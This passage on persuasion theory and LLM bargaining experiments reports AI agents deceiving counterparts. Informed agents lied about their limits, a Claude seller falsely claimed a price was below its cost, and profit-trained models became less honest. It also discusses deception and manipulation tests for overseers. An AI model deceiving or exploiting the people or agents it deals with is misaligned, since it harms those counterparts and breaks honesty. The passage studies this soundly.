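Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they cost nothing to send, bind nobody and come without proof. In the supplier case, cheap talk cannot produce a sale to a Bayesian buyer. If one message led to a sale more often than another, the supplier's agent would always send that one, for sound and faulty components alike. So every message it actually sends must lead to a sale equally often. For the buyer ever to buy, it would then have to be at least 50 percent confident after every message that the component is sound. But its beliefs after the different messages must average 30 percent, the confidence it started with, so it never buys. As in the used-car example, the sound components go unsold too.

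Cheap talk works better when the two agents' interests partly coincide. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the better-informed agent then reports only a range that contains the truth. For example, suppose quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The buyer wants to place an order whose size matches the quality, the supplier wants the order to be 0.1 larger than that, and each agent's loss is the square of the distance from its ideal. The most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the buyer responds by ordering 0.15 or 0.65 respectively. At a quality of exactly 0.3, the supplier would like an order of 0.4, which is equally far from both. At any lower quality it prefers the smaller order, so it has no reason to lie. If the supplier wanted the order to be larger by 0.25 or more, its messages would carry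 no information.

Having more than one thing to sell also helps the sender. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, found that a sender whose preferences do not depend on the truth gains credibility by degrading the information that serves it. Suppose the supplier offers models A and B. Each suits the buyer with probability 0.3, and neither does with probability 0.4. If the supplier earns 1 on either model, its agent can name the one that suits, or pick at random if neither does. The model it names then suits the buyer with probability 0.6, so the buyer buys it.

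If model B earns the supplier 2, the agent is tempted to name B every time. But it can make its recommendation of B less reliable by naming B in three quarters of the cases where neither model suits. B is then suitable only half the time when the agent names it, so the buyer is indifferent and may buy it only half the time. If so, both recommendations are worth 1 to the supplier, and the agent has no reason to favour B. This doesn't work for a supplier with only one component to sell, because there is no second recommendation to balance against the first.

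### A reporting rule announced in advance

The supplier does much better if it can bind itself to a reporting rule before it learns the component's condition, and if the buyer knows the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, introduced this model with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who thinks the defendant is 30 percent likely to be guilty. The same numbers apply to the supplier. Its agent commits to recommending every sound component and a fraction *x* of the faulty ones. After a recommendation, the buyer's belief is

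P(sound | recommended) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*),

which is at least one half as long as *x* is no more than 3/7. At *x* = 3/7, the agent recommends 60 of every 100 components, 30 of them sound and 30 faulty. The buyer takes all 60 and breaks even, and the supplier gets 0.6. The buyer is indifferent at this point, and the model assumes that it then buys. If it didn't, the supplier could win it over by recommending very slightly fewer faulty components.

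No other rule sells more, because a buyer that needs to be 50 percent sure will accept at most one faulty component for each sound one, and only 30 in 100 are sound. More generally, if the buyer starts with a belief *p* and needs a belief *t* to buy, the supplier can sell at most a share *p*/*t* of its components. With the earlier price of 60 and prior of 50 percent, the limit is 0.5/0.6, or 83 percent.

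Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating gives the sender more, so a tester can use the bound as a check. If an agent sells well over 60 percent of such components in the long run, either the buyer is not the well-informed Bayesian that the model assumes or something has changed the buyer's payoffs.

The supplier's difficulty is sticking to the rule, because its agent would gain 1 by recommending any of the 40 components it should not recommend. A buyer that expects this will ignore the recommendations, and the supplier is back to cheap talk. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) shows that, apart from exceptional cases, a sender benefits from commitment exactly when its best rule involves chance. The supplier's best rule does, since it recommends some faulty components but not other, identical ones. If the supplier could commit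 but the law forbade randomising, it would do best to report truthfully and sell 30 percent. Kamenica and Lin also find that, with two actions and many possible states of the world, commitment has value for about three quarters of all possible combinations of preferences.

Commitment is realistic when something outside the sender enforces it. The examples in *Bayesian Persuasion* include prosecutors' legal duty to disclose evidence, schools' grading policies and drug trials whose design the company must register before it collects data. The supplier could get the same effect by building a bench test that passes every sound component and 3/7 of the faulty ones, and letting the buyer watch. The supplier's agent would not need to know which components are sound. An AI agent might commit itself by running on published instructions, but the buyer would need a way to check that it was using them.

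### Evidence and silence

The outcome changes again if the supplier's agent has an inspection report that it can withhold but cannot forge. When the component is sound, the agent shows the report and makes the sale. A buyer that sees no report concludes that the component is faulty and refuses to buy. The supplier sells 30 percent of its components, and the buyer's expected payoff is 0.3, the most it can get at this price.

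The same thing happens when quality comes in many grades. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. A seller with seven apples in the box would say "at least seven", so buyers can infer from "at least six" that the box holds exactly six, and from silence that it is empty. The best sellers have a reason to separate themselves from the rest, then so do the best of those who remain, and so on down. Economists call this process unravelling.

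*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves that a Bayesian buyer always learns the true quality of a product from a salesman who can disclose everything. The salesman would disclose everything rather than let the buyer underestimate the quality, so the buyer's estimates are never too low. Because a Bayesian buyer's estimates are also right on average, they are never too high either.

A guarantee can take the place of evidence. Grossman shows that if nobody can verify quality but everyone can see whether a product breaks down, rational buyers will treat anything less than a full warranty as an attempt to mislead them. In the supplier case, a seller who promises a full refund on faulty components pays nothing if the components are sound and gains nothing by selling faulty ones.

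Sellers often resist disclosure, which would make little sense if buyers always assumed the worst about silence. In 1998, for instance, the US National Restaurant Association opposed a requirement that restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grades. One explanation is that buyers often cannot tell whether a silent seller has anything to hide. Suppose only half of all components have been inspected, and the buyer starts out 70 percent confident that any given component is sound. Out of 100 components, 35 are sound and have a report to prove it. The other 65 arrive without a report. Of these, 35 are sound, so the buyer is 54 percent confident in each and buys them too. The supplier can therefore safely withhold the bad reports it has on 15 of them. If it had to show those reports, the buyer's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 0.55.

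A buyer's limited attention also protects a seller who withholds information. Milgrom considers a buyer that can take in only some of the data, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable items that fit. The buyer knows this and discounts what it hears, so it is not fooled on average, but it never learns what the seller left out.

Most real claims fall between cheap talk and proof, because the speaker can lie but faces a penalty for it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Navin Kartik (2009), models such claims. In the supplier case, suppose each false claim carries a penalty *c* for the supplier, perhaps in lost reputation. If *c* is greater than 1, the supplier never gains by lying, and the buyer gets 0.3, as it would with proof. If *c* is less than 1, the supplier's agent falsely vouches for 3/7 of the faulty components, and the buyer accepts a claim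 with probability *c*, so the expected gain from a lie equals the penalty. Raising a small penalty therefore increases sales, but the buyer gains nothing until the penalty exceeds the value of a sale.

### The cost of believing everything

So far the buyer has allowed for the supplier's incentives. A credulous buyer that accepts every claim buys every component, because the supplier's agent describes them all as sound. Its expected payoff is −0.4, while the supplier gets 1.

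| Situation | Share sold (and supplier's payoff) | Buyer's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims without proof, Bayesian buyer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announced rule that the supplier must follow | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Proof that the supplier can show or withhold | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Claims without proof, credulous buyer | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

The total is the same in the last three rows because selling a faulty component only moves money from the buyer to the supplier. Value is lost only in the first row, where the sound components go unsold. Someone who looked only at the total would overlook the exploitation of a credulous buyer, just as they would overlook successful coercion.

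### Why an informed Bayesian target is safe on average

The Bayesian buyer never does worse than 0 in the table, which is what it would get by ignoring the supplier. This holds in general. Let *μ*(*s*) be the prior probability of state *s*, *φ*(*m*|*s*) the probability that the influencer sends message *m* in that state, and *u*(*a*, *s*) the target's payoff from action *a*. Let *a*₀ be the target's best action if it ignores all messages, and *a*ₘ the action it takes after message *m*. A Bayesian target that knows *φ* chooses *a*ₘ to maximise its expected payoff given *m*, so for every message

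Σₛ *μ*(*s*) *φ*(*m*|*s*) *u*(*a*ₘ, *s*) ≥ Σₛ *μ*(*s*) *φ*(*m*|*s*) *u*(*a*₀, *s*).

When we sum these inequalities over all messages, the left side becomes the target's expected payoff from responding to what it hears. On the right side, the probabilities *φ*(*m*|*s*) sum to 1 in each state, which leaves Σₛ *μ*(*s*) *u*(*a*₀, *s*), the expected payoff from ignoring the messages. The target therefore cannot expect to do worse by responding to the messages than by ignoring them.

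This guarantee holds only on average, and half the buyers who follow a recommendation under the 3/7 rule still end up with a faulty component. It also only compares listening to the supplier with ignoring it, so a supplier with an announced rule can still deprive the buyer of the 0.3 it would get from full disclosure. The proof assumes that the target has a correct prior, knows the reporting rule and has fixed preferences, and that nobody else reacts to the message. An influencer can do harm if any of these assumptions fails.

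A buyer with a wrong prior can lose even if the influencer keeps its word. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies persuasion between agents that start with different beliefs. For example, quality at the factory may have slipped so that only 10 percent of components are sound, while the buyer still believes 30 percent are. If the supplier's agent follows the 3/7 rule exactly, it recommends the 10 sound components in every 100 and about 39 of the faulty ones. The buyer accepts them all, and its average payoff is −0.29.

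A buyer can do worse if it is mistaken about the rule. If the supplier's agent announces the 3/7 rule but recommends everything, a buyer that trusts the announcement buys everything and gets −0.4. The credulous buyer, which acts as though the agent vouches only for sound components, gets the same result. Credulity can thus be modelled as a false belief about how the speaker chooses its messages.

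The third assumption fails if the message changes what the target wants. Kamenica (2019), a review of persuasion research, distinguishes providing information from changing preferences with incentives or threats, and from making an action easier. The proof covers only providing information. If a sales pitch gets the buyer to treat a faulty component as a loss of 0.4 instead of 1, the buyer will buy without any evidence, because its expected payoff is now 0.3 − 0.28 = 0.02, compared with −0.4 under its original preferences. The proof doesn't cover threats either, because they change the payoffs.

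Finally, a true message can hurt its target if other agents hear it. A buyer that is 70 percent confident a component is sound would buy it without any report and expect a payoff of 0.4. But if the supplier publishes reliable reports on every component, rival buyers may bid up the price of the sound ones until buying them yields no profit. The original buyer then gets 0, even though it has learned something true and responded correctly. It cannot protect itself by ignoring the reports, because its rivals will still read them.

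### Is the announced rule manipulation?

The 3/7 rule looks manipulative because the supplier designs it purely to raise sales, half of the recommended components are faulty, and the buyer gets none of the gain. Kamenica and Gentzkow themselves write of a sender's "intent of manipulating" the receiver's action.

But the rule is not manipulation if manipulation has to be hidden from the target. The buyer already knows how and why the supplier's agent chooses its recommendations. A note explaining this would not change the buyer's decision, so the influence passes the test suggested earlier for AI targets. The condition of each component stays secret, but the buyer knows this and knows the odds. "Persuasion" is the better word, though the buyer may reasonably object to how little it gets. Under Klenk's test of carelessness, the rule would probably count as manipulation, because the supplier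 chose it without regard to the buyer's reasons.

Of every 100 components, the supplier's agent recommends 30 that are faulty, and Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of deception also seems to count those recommendations as deceptive. But as in the war game, the target's belief is accurate, because the buyer thinks a recommended component is 50 percent likely to be sound, and it is. It is hard to see how a buyer whose probabilities are all accurate has been deceived in any sense that should worry an overseer.

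The effect of a message depends largely on what the buyer takes it to mean. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) repeats the economist Joel Sobel's point that lying requires a common understanding of what words mean, which cheap talk models lack. In the model of an announced rule, the rule supplies the meaning, so "recommended" means "50 percent likely to be sound". The supplier's agent could instead write "inspected and found sound" on the same 60 components. A buyer that kept the rule in mind would behave just as before, but one that went by the ordinary meaning of the words would be wrong about half of them. A rule that the buyer could have read but did not is in practice hidden. LLM agents work with ordinary language, so a tester should not assume that a rule in the small print overrides the words in the message.

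### Keeping the rule secret

An influencer does no better in equilibrium by hiding its rule than by announcing it. Li and Zhu (2023), in *On the Price of Transparency*, compare overt persuasion, where the sender announces its rule, with covert signalling, where the receiver sees only the message. They define the price of transparency as the sender's equilibrium payoff under covert signalling divided by its payoff under overt persuasion, and show that this ratio is never above 1 when payoffs are positive. Secrecy does not help because, in equilibrium, the receiver correctly infers the rule and knows that the sender is free to exaggerate whenever that would raise its payoff. In the supplier case, hiding the rule returns the game to cheap talk, and the supplier gets 0 instead of 0.6.

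Secrecy can hurt the better-informed agent even when both agents want almost the same thing. In the example where the supplier wants an order 0.1 larger than the buyer does, the supplier's best announced rule is to tell the truth. It then gets an order 0.1 too small, for a loss of 0.01. With a hidden rule, its expected loss in the two-message equilibrium is about 0.041. If it wants an order only 0.01 larger, the losses are 0.0001 and 0.0034, so secrecy makes the loss 34 times as large. By contrast, Li and Zhu show that secrecy makes no difference in a zero-sum game, where one agent's gain is always the other's loss, because the receiver has no reason to listen either way.

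These comparisons assume that the target infers the rule correctly. If a buyer wrongly assumes the 3/7 rule, a supplier that hides its actual rule can recommend everything and get 1 instead of 0.6. Secrecy therefore helps the influencer when the target is mistaken, but otherwise leaves it worse off or, at best, no better off. Overseers have a practical reason to care about secrecy, because an agent that does better with a target when its method is secret is probably exploiting that target's mistake.

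### When the buyer can commit too

A supplier that announces a binding rule has two advantages over the buyer. It knows more, and it moves first. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, argue that the standard model conflates these advantages. If the supplier's agent recommends a fraction *x* of the faulty components, where *x* is at most 3/7, the supplier gets 0.3 + 0.7*x* and the buyer gets 0.3 − 0.7*x*. Choosing a rule therefore divides a surplus of 0.6 between them. A supplier that can make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal chooses *x* = 3/7 and keeps the whole surplus.

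The buyer could move first instead, by announcing that it will ignore all recommendations unless the supplier adopts a fully honest rule. The supplier then gets 0.3 if it adopts that rule and nothing otherwise, so it does best to be honest. It still knows more than the buyer, but it now gets only half the surplus. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of fair bargaining, gives the same rule, because it maximises the product of the two agents' gains, (0.3 + 0.7*x*)(0.3 − 0.7*x*), which is highest when *x* is zero.

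The supplier may doubt that the buyer would carry out a threat to ignore useful recommendations. Under the 3/7 rule, the buyer loses nothing by ignoring them, because its payoff is 0 either way. But if the supplier recommends only one in seven of the faulty components, ignoring the recommendations would lower the buyer's payoff by 0.2. Lin and colleagues reply that in a long relationship a temporary refusal can be rational, since it pushes the sender to be more honest later.

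They tested this idea with language models instructed to play as rational, self-interested agents. Of five models, only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the known solutions to simpler problems well enough to continue. In the persuasion game, the agent making the final proposal could get at most 0.67, and an equal split would have given it 0.33. With o3, it averaged 0.66 when the same agent always proposed and 0.49 when the two took turns. Taking turns therefore moved the outcome only about halfway to an equal split, with 12 runs per setting. The instructions also limit what the experiment can show about propensity, because models told to maximise their payoffs could work out the value of moving first, but a buyer's agent with ordinary instructions might never demand a more honest rule.

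## Information advantages in bargaining between AI agents

So far the supplier's private information has been about the quality of a component sold at a fixed price. When the price is negotiable, each agent also has a limit: the highest price the buyer would pay, or the lowest the supplier would accept. An agent that knows the other's limit should be able to push the price closer to it. Researchers have tested whether LLM agents do this, and in several experiments the better-informed agent did worse.

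In a simple theoretical example, a component costs the supplier 40 to make and is worth between 40 and 100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. The supplier names one price, and the buyer accepts or rejects it. If the supplier does not know the value, a price *p* sells with probability (100 − *p*)/60, so its expected profit is (*p* − 40)(100 − *p*)/60. This is highest at a price of 70, which sells half the time and gives an expected profit of 15. If the supplier knows the value, it can ask for just under that amount and sell every time, for an expected profit of almost 30. The buyer's expected gain falls from 7.5 to almost nothing.

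If the buyer names the price instead, the supplier gains nothing from knowing what the component is worth to the buyer, because it does best to accept any price above 40 regardless. The value of an information advantage in bargaining therefore depends on who makes the offers.

### Agents that did worse for knowing more

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had pairs of LLM agents bargain over cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was a random amount between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's a random amount between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal was always possible. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. If six rounds passed without a trade, both got nothing.

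The agents bargained under four conditions: both knew both limits, only the seller knew the other's limit, only the buyer did, or neither did. An agent that did not know the other's limit still knew the range it came from. Each of five models bargained against a copy of itself, 80 times per condition. The table gives the seller's advantage, which is the seller's share of the surplus minus the buyer's. Zero is an even split, and −0.41 means the buyer got about 70 percent and the seller about 29 percent, with the rest lost to failed negotiations.

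| Model | Both know | Only seller knows | Only buyer knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.04 | −0.41 | +0.36 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.13 | −0.41 | +0.29 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.08 | −0.33 | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.00 | −0.19 | +0.33 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.30 | +0.19 |

All the figures in the second column are negative and all those in the third are positive. These ten signs are the opposite of what we would expect if knowledge were an advantage. At least 97.5 percent of negotiations ended in a deal in every condition, so the differences are almost entirely in price.

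The second and last columns show how knowing the buyer's limit affected a seller's share of the surplus. Sonnet 4.6 sellers got 47 percent when neither side knew the other's limit, but 29 percent when only the seller did. Across all five models, sellers that learned the buyer's limit lost 15 to 19 percentage points, and buyers that learned the seller's limit lost 6 to 21. A seller could have ignored what it knew and bargained as before, so a Bayesian agent would not have lost from knowing the limit unless the buyer also bargained differently.

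The theoretical prediction is less firm here than in the take-it-or-leave-it case. When both agents know both limits, any price between the limits can be an equilibrium in the last round, because if both name it, neither can gain by changing its price alone. Miceli-Barone and colleagues therefore treat the prediction, which comes from related but different bargaining rules, as a point of comparison. Still, information would hurt whichever side had it only in an unusual equilibrium.

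The informed agents did try to mislead. GPT-5.2 read the transcripts and rated how honest each informed agent was about its own limit. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true claims, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant being fully helpful even against its own interest. It also rated the uninformed agents' credulity, where 0 meant ignoring the other side's claims, 2 meant weighing them critically, and 4 meant trusting them completely. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, and uninformed agents between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity. A second AI judge also rated the informed agents' honesty well below 2, though it classed more of their claims as outright lies. The models thus had a propensity to mislead but not the capability to profit from it, so a tester who looked only at prices would have missed the propensity.

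Misleading claims can also hurt the agent that makes them. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, describe a negotiation in which a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the item at 26.6. The buyer offered 25. The seller noted in its private reasoning that this would give it a profit of 2.6, but it told the buyer that 25 was below its cost and asked for 34. The buyer then inferred in its own reasoning that the seller's cost was above 25, and it raised its offer to 26. The seller refused again, with another false claim about its cost, and neither agent earned anything.

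### Why ignorance paid

Opening offers explain much of the result. Suppose the rice seller's limit is $1.80 and the buyer's is $2.40, leaving a surplus of 60 cents. When both agents knew both limits, each opened on average by claiming 88 percent of the surplus, which here means a bid of about $1.87 and an ask of about $2.33. The midpoint, $2.10, splits the surplus evenly. A buyer that knew only that the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 typically opened about a fifth of the way up that range, at $1.38. If the seller still asked $2.33 and the two agents then moved towards each other by equal amounts, they would meet at about $1.86, and the buyer would get 54 of the 60 cents.

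The uninformed agents conceded more than agents with full information, but their opening offers were so extreme that they still finished ahead. About two thirds of these offers were beyond the other side's true limit, compared with 5 to 7 percent when both agents knew both limits. Both agents chose their opening offers before either had read a message, so no lie could have influenced these offers.

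The informed agents were also too soft. They opened slightly less aggressively than agents in the full-information condition and conceded more. In their final offers, informed sellers claimed 0.13 less of the surplus than sellers did under full information, while uninformed buyers claimed 0.12 more. The price is the midpoint of the two final offers, so each side accounted for about half of the shift in price. When the buyer was the informed side, buyers claimed 0.21 less and sellers claimed 0.18 more.

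In negotiations between GPT-5.2 agents, messages mattered less than price offers. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages, the uninformed buyer's price advantage fell from 0.18 of the surplus to 0.10, while the uninformed seller's advantage hardly changed.

They compare the result to Thomas Schelling's 1960 observation that weakness is often strength in bargaining, because a side that cannot give way leaves the other to choose between conceding and losing the deal. An agent that does not know its bid is hopeless has no reason to avoid making it, so its ignorance can work like a commitment not to give way. The comparison is only partly apt, since these agents gave ground, which a binding commitment would have prevented. An informed seller that expected them to give ground could have waited a round or two.

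A buyer might gain by deliberately keeping its own agent uninformed, but in these tests the gain depended on facing an informed and accommodating seller. Sonnet 4.6 buyers got 70 percent of the surplus when only the seller knew both limits, compared with 52 percent when both sides knew them and 53 percent when neither did. The design also made extreme openings carry little risk, because the two ranges never overlapped, so a deal was always possible, and the agents had six rounds in which to recover. If a deal might not be possible, or if an insulting bid could end the talks, the same opening would sometimes lose a good trade. It is also unclear how general the effect is, since every model bargained only with itself and Qwen3-8B, an older and smaller model, did not show it.

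Informed agents also bargain softly under quite different rules. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. An informed agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. On a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is ideal, giving the list to the seller lowered the seller's average payoff from 0.45 to 0.40 and raised the buyer's from 0.65 to 0.72. Giving it to the buyer raised the buyer's payoff by only 0.016, about one standard error. The agents had taken in the information, since they correctly named the other side's priorities in their reasoning. Informed sellers used it mainly to offer buyers what they wanted, without asking for anything in return.

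### Where the informed side gained

Exact information about the other side did help when an agent could make the only offer. Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on bargaining over a single item. In the shortest version, one agent named a price and the other accepted or refused. When the seller named the price, telling it the buyer's exact value raised its average gain with all ten models, compared with a baseline in which both sides knew only that a profitable price existed. When the buyer named the price, the same information did not help the seller with nine of the ten models, and with some it reduced the seller's gain. The comparison is slightly imperfect because, when only the seller was informed, the buyer lacked the baseline's assurance that a deal was possible. The pattern still matches the prediction for take-it-or-leave-it offers.

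Giving both agents the exact values left neither with an information advantage, but it increased the advantage of making the offer. Among completed deals, GPT-5.1 sellers that named the price got 69 percent of the surplus in the baseline and 97 percent when both agents knew everything. Sellers that responded to an offer instead got 27 percent in the baseline and less than 1 percent when both agents knew everything.

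The same researchers also ran an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. All four models tested in it profited from one-sided information: the sellers' share rose when only sellers knew everyone's exact values and fell when only buyers did. Offers were simultaneous, as in the rice negotiations, but the auction had no later rounds in which an informed agent could concede. The uninformed agents also had no range of likely values from which to pick an extreme opening offer. These results suggest that LLM agents can use information to set one price but tend to lose that advantage over a series of concessions.

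In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a supplier agent and a purchaser agent bargain for up to ten rounds, with the supplier proposing first in each. In the first condition, the supplier had no special knowledge of the purchaser. In later conditions it received a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry, then confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, and finally the highest price the purchaser would pay. In a market with a supplier's cost of 40 and a purchaser's limit of 120, the supplier's share of the surplus peaked at 56 percent in the last condition, at a price of about 85. In a second market, with a cost of 70 and a limit of 150, it peaked at 68 percent, at a price of about 124.

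Huang and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that a large information advantage leads to exploitation. They ran each setting only three times, and 56 percent is close to an even split. Their formal definition of exploitation requires the informed agent to gain while collective welfare falls, but a higher price only moves money from the purchaser to the supplier. Welfare did fall in the second market when the supplier knew about the purchaser's hurry and lack of alternatives but not its limit, because almost no negotiations ended in a deal. However, the supplier gained nothing from those failures. The middle conditions also do not test information alone, because a supplier that knows the purchaser has no alternatives knows it has a power advantage.

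Even so, the direction of the result is plausible, and the order of offers may explain why it differs from the rice negotiations. The purchaser always received the supplier's price before making an offer, so it had to respond to a high figure, whereas the uninformed rice buyer made its own extreme offer at the same time as the seller.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* studies a buyer and a seller who take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low, so a buyer with high demand can gain by pretending it is low. The models' reasoning showed some intention to do this in an average of about 14 percent of the high-demand buyer's turns. Because the buyer always had this private information, the study cannot show how much the information was worth.

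The study did vary the agents' patience. The prompts told both agents how much value each would lose with every round of delay, from 10 percent for the most patient to 60 percent for the least. The experimental factors together explained only 15 percent of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained variation, and the buyer's type of demand for 2 percent. The effect of patience was still large. Buyers got 40 percent of the surplus when they were the impatient side and 71 percent when the seller was. In equilibrium the figures would have been about 13 and 91 percent. Patience is a form of power advantage because an agent that loses less from delay can hold out longer. The models did not make full use of that advantage either.

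### Training an agent for profit

Off-the-shelf models may waste an information advantage because they weren't trained to exploit one. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to bargain for profit. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, and nothing in it encouraged or punished deception. They trained some copies as buyers and others as sellers, using two training algorithms. The agent being trained always had the information advantage and faced an untrained opponent.

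Trained buyers lowered the average price by about 0.45 of the surplus, and trained sellers raised it by 0.35 or 0.47, depending on the algorithm. Honesty also fell, by about 0.35 points on the five-step scale for buyers and by 0.44 or 0.72 points for sellers. The most aggressive sellers pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so their untrained opponents, who had been getting 63 percent of the surplus in completed deals, lost money on average. But these sellers' deal rate also fell by 28 percentage points, which reduced their gain from the higher prices.

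Sellers seem to have learned mostly to bargain hard rather than to use information, since they raised prices by similar amounts whether or not they knew the buyer's limit. Buyers do seem to have learned to use information. They lowered the price by about 0.45 when they knew the seller's limit but the seller did not know theirs, and by only 0.12 to 0.21 when they did not know the seller's limit.

Messages also had mixed effects. Without them, one version of the trained buyer lost almost all of its price advantage, while the other kept it. The most aggressive seller kept its high prices without messages, but when it was the informed side, its deal rate fell from 76 to 30 percent. Its messages seem to have made buyers more willing to accept those prices.

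Training one model to play both roles against itself produced unfair deals, with prices moving in the seller's favour, and fewer negotiations succeeded. In one condition, the two agents' combined payoff fell from 90 to 83 percent of the available surplus. All these results come from a single small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, although the price effects went in the same direction for goods worth up to $10,000. The findings are a reason for caution about training negotiators on profit alone, because untrained opponents bore much of the loss.

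### Better agents and better-informed agents

An agent can also win through a capability advantage, by bargaining better than the other agent rather than knowing more. This could happen in Project Deal, a marketplace in which Claude models traded employees' belongings. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them, and in the other two each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. Each agent worked from the same interview with its owner whichever model it ran on, so the stronger model had no extra information about what its owner wanted or would pay.

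People with Opus got better prices and completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices. The price estimates may overstate the difference between the models, because Opus may also have been better at finding promising deals.

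The people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage, either when they rated the fairness of single deals or when they ranked their overall results. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. They had seen the results of all four markets before answering, but did not know which model had represented them in each. Anthropic could detect the disadvantage only because different models had sold the same items.

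A more capable model does not always get the better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better against the weaker GPT-5-mini, whether as buyer or seller, than another copy of GPT-5-mini did. This pattern did not hold between models from different developers. Alibaba's flagship Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent of the surplus when it sold to the flagship models of OpenAI and Google.

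Information is also of little use to an agent that cannot do the calculations. GPT-4o-mini buyers knew the demand for the product and had instructions to refuse any loss, yet they accepted contracts with an expected loss in 34 percent of negotiations. Telling both agents the same facts removes an information advantage, but would not have helped these buyers or the people Haiku represented.

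## When one agent models the other better

Two agents who know the same facts can still be unequal, because one may predict the other's reactions better. In the car-sale negotiations, informed agents could name the other side's priorities but mostly failed to plan around them. An agent that does plan around them can work out how each of its actions would change the other's beliefs or habits and pick the action whose effect suits it best, perhaps without needing to lie or threaten.

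### Levels of theory of mind

In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend. Modellers divide it into levels. An agent at the lowest level does not think about the other agent. An agent one level up models the other as a lowest-level agent, an agent two levels up models the other as an agent that models it, and so on.

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, study these levels in a game with three stages:

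1. A buyer walks down one arm of a corridor to an apple or down the other arm to an orange, and eats the fruit it reaches. It gains what the fruit is worth to it minus the distance.
2. A seller, which has watched this, sets a price for each fruit. It knows the distances but not what the fruits are worth to the buyer.
3. The buyer buys one of the fruits and gains its worth minus its price. The seller gets the price.

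The values of the two fruits always add up to 10, as do the distances and the prices. Each agent assumes that the other is exactly one level below it.

| Level | Agent | Its model of the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Naive buyer | None |
| 0 | Trusting seller | A naive buyer |
| 1 | Deceptive buyer | A trusting seller |
| 2 | Sceptical seller | A deceptive buyer |
| 3 | Second-guessing buyer | A sceptical seller |

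Suppose the orange is worth 9.5 to the buyer and is 9 steps away, while the apple is worth 0.5 and is 1 step away. These figures leave out the small random errors that agents make in the original model. A naive buyer walks to the orange, because it would gain 0.5 by doing so and lose 0.5 by walking to the apple. The trusting seller reasons that a buyer would walk 9 steps only for an orange worth at least 9, so it prices the orange just under 9. The buyer accepts and gains another 0.5, for a total of about 1.

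A deceptive buyer foresees this and eats the apple instead. It loses 0.5, but the seller now wrongly concludes that the orange is worth less than 9. If the seller initially thought every value from 0 to 10 equally likely, its best price for both fruits is now about 5. The buyer gets its orange for 5, and its total rises to about 4. The seller gets 5 instead of 9. The buyer planted false evidence without saying anything, though doing so left it 1 worse off in the first stage than eating the orange would have.

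A sceptical seller knows that a deceptive buyer will take a very close apple whichever fruit it prefers. The seller therefore ignores the choice and prices both fruits at 5, as it would have done without watching. In this example, scepticism gains the seller almost nothing, because it avoids a false belief but still cannot learn which fruit the buyer prefers. The seller does better when the buyer walks to the more distant fruit. A naive buyer walks 7 steps for an apple worth more than 7, but a deceptive buyer does so only if the apple is worth at least about 7.5, so a sceptical seller can infer a stronger preference from this walk.

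The second-guessing buyer has few tricks left, and they work mostly when the two fruits are about equally far away. The advantage of going one level deeper therefore shrinks in this game, while the amount of computation grows quickly. An agent that considers 10 possible types of opponent has to solve about 10 planning problems at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3.

Alon and colleagues did not reward any agent for deceiving. The buyers wanted only fruit, and deception was the best way to get it cheaply from a seller that drew conclusions from their behaviour. Alon and colleagues stress that theory of mind alone does not lead to deception. If the buyer's and seller's interests had aligned, the buyer could have used the same reasoning to make its preferences clearer.

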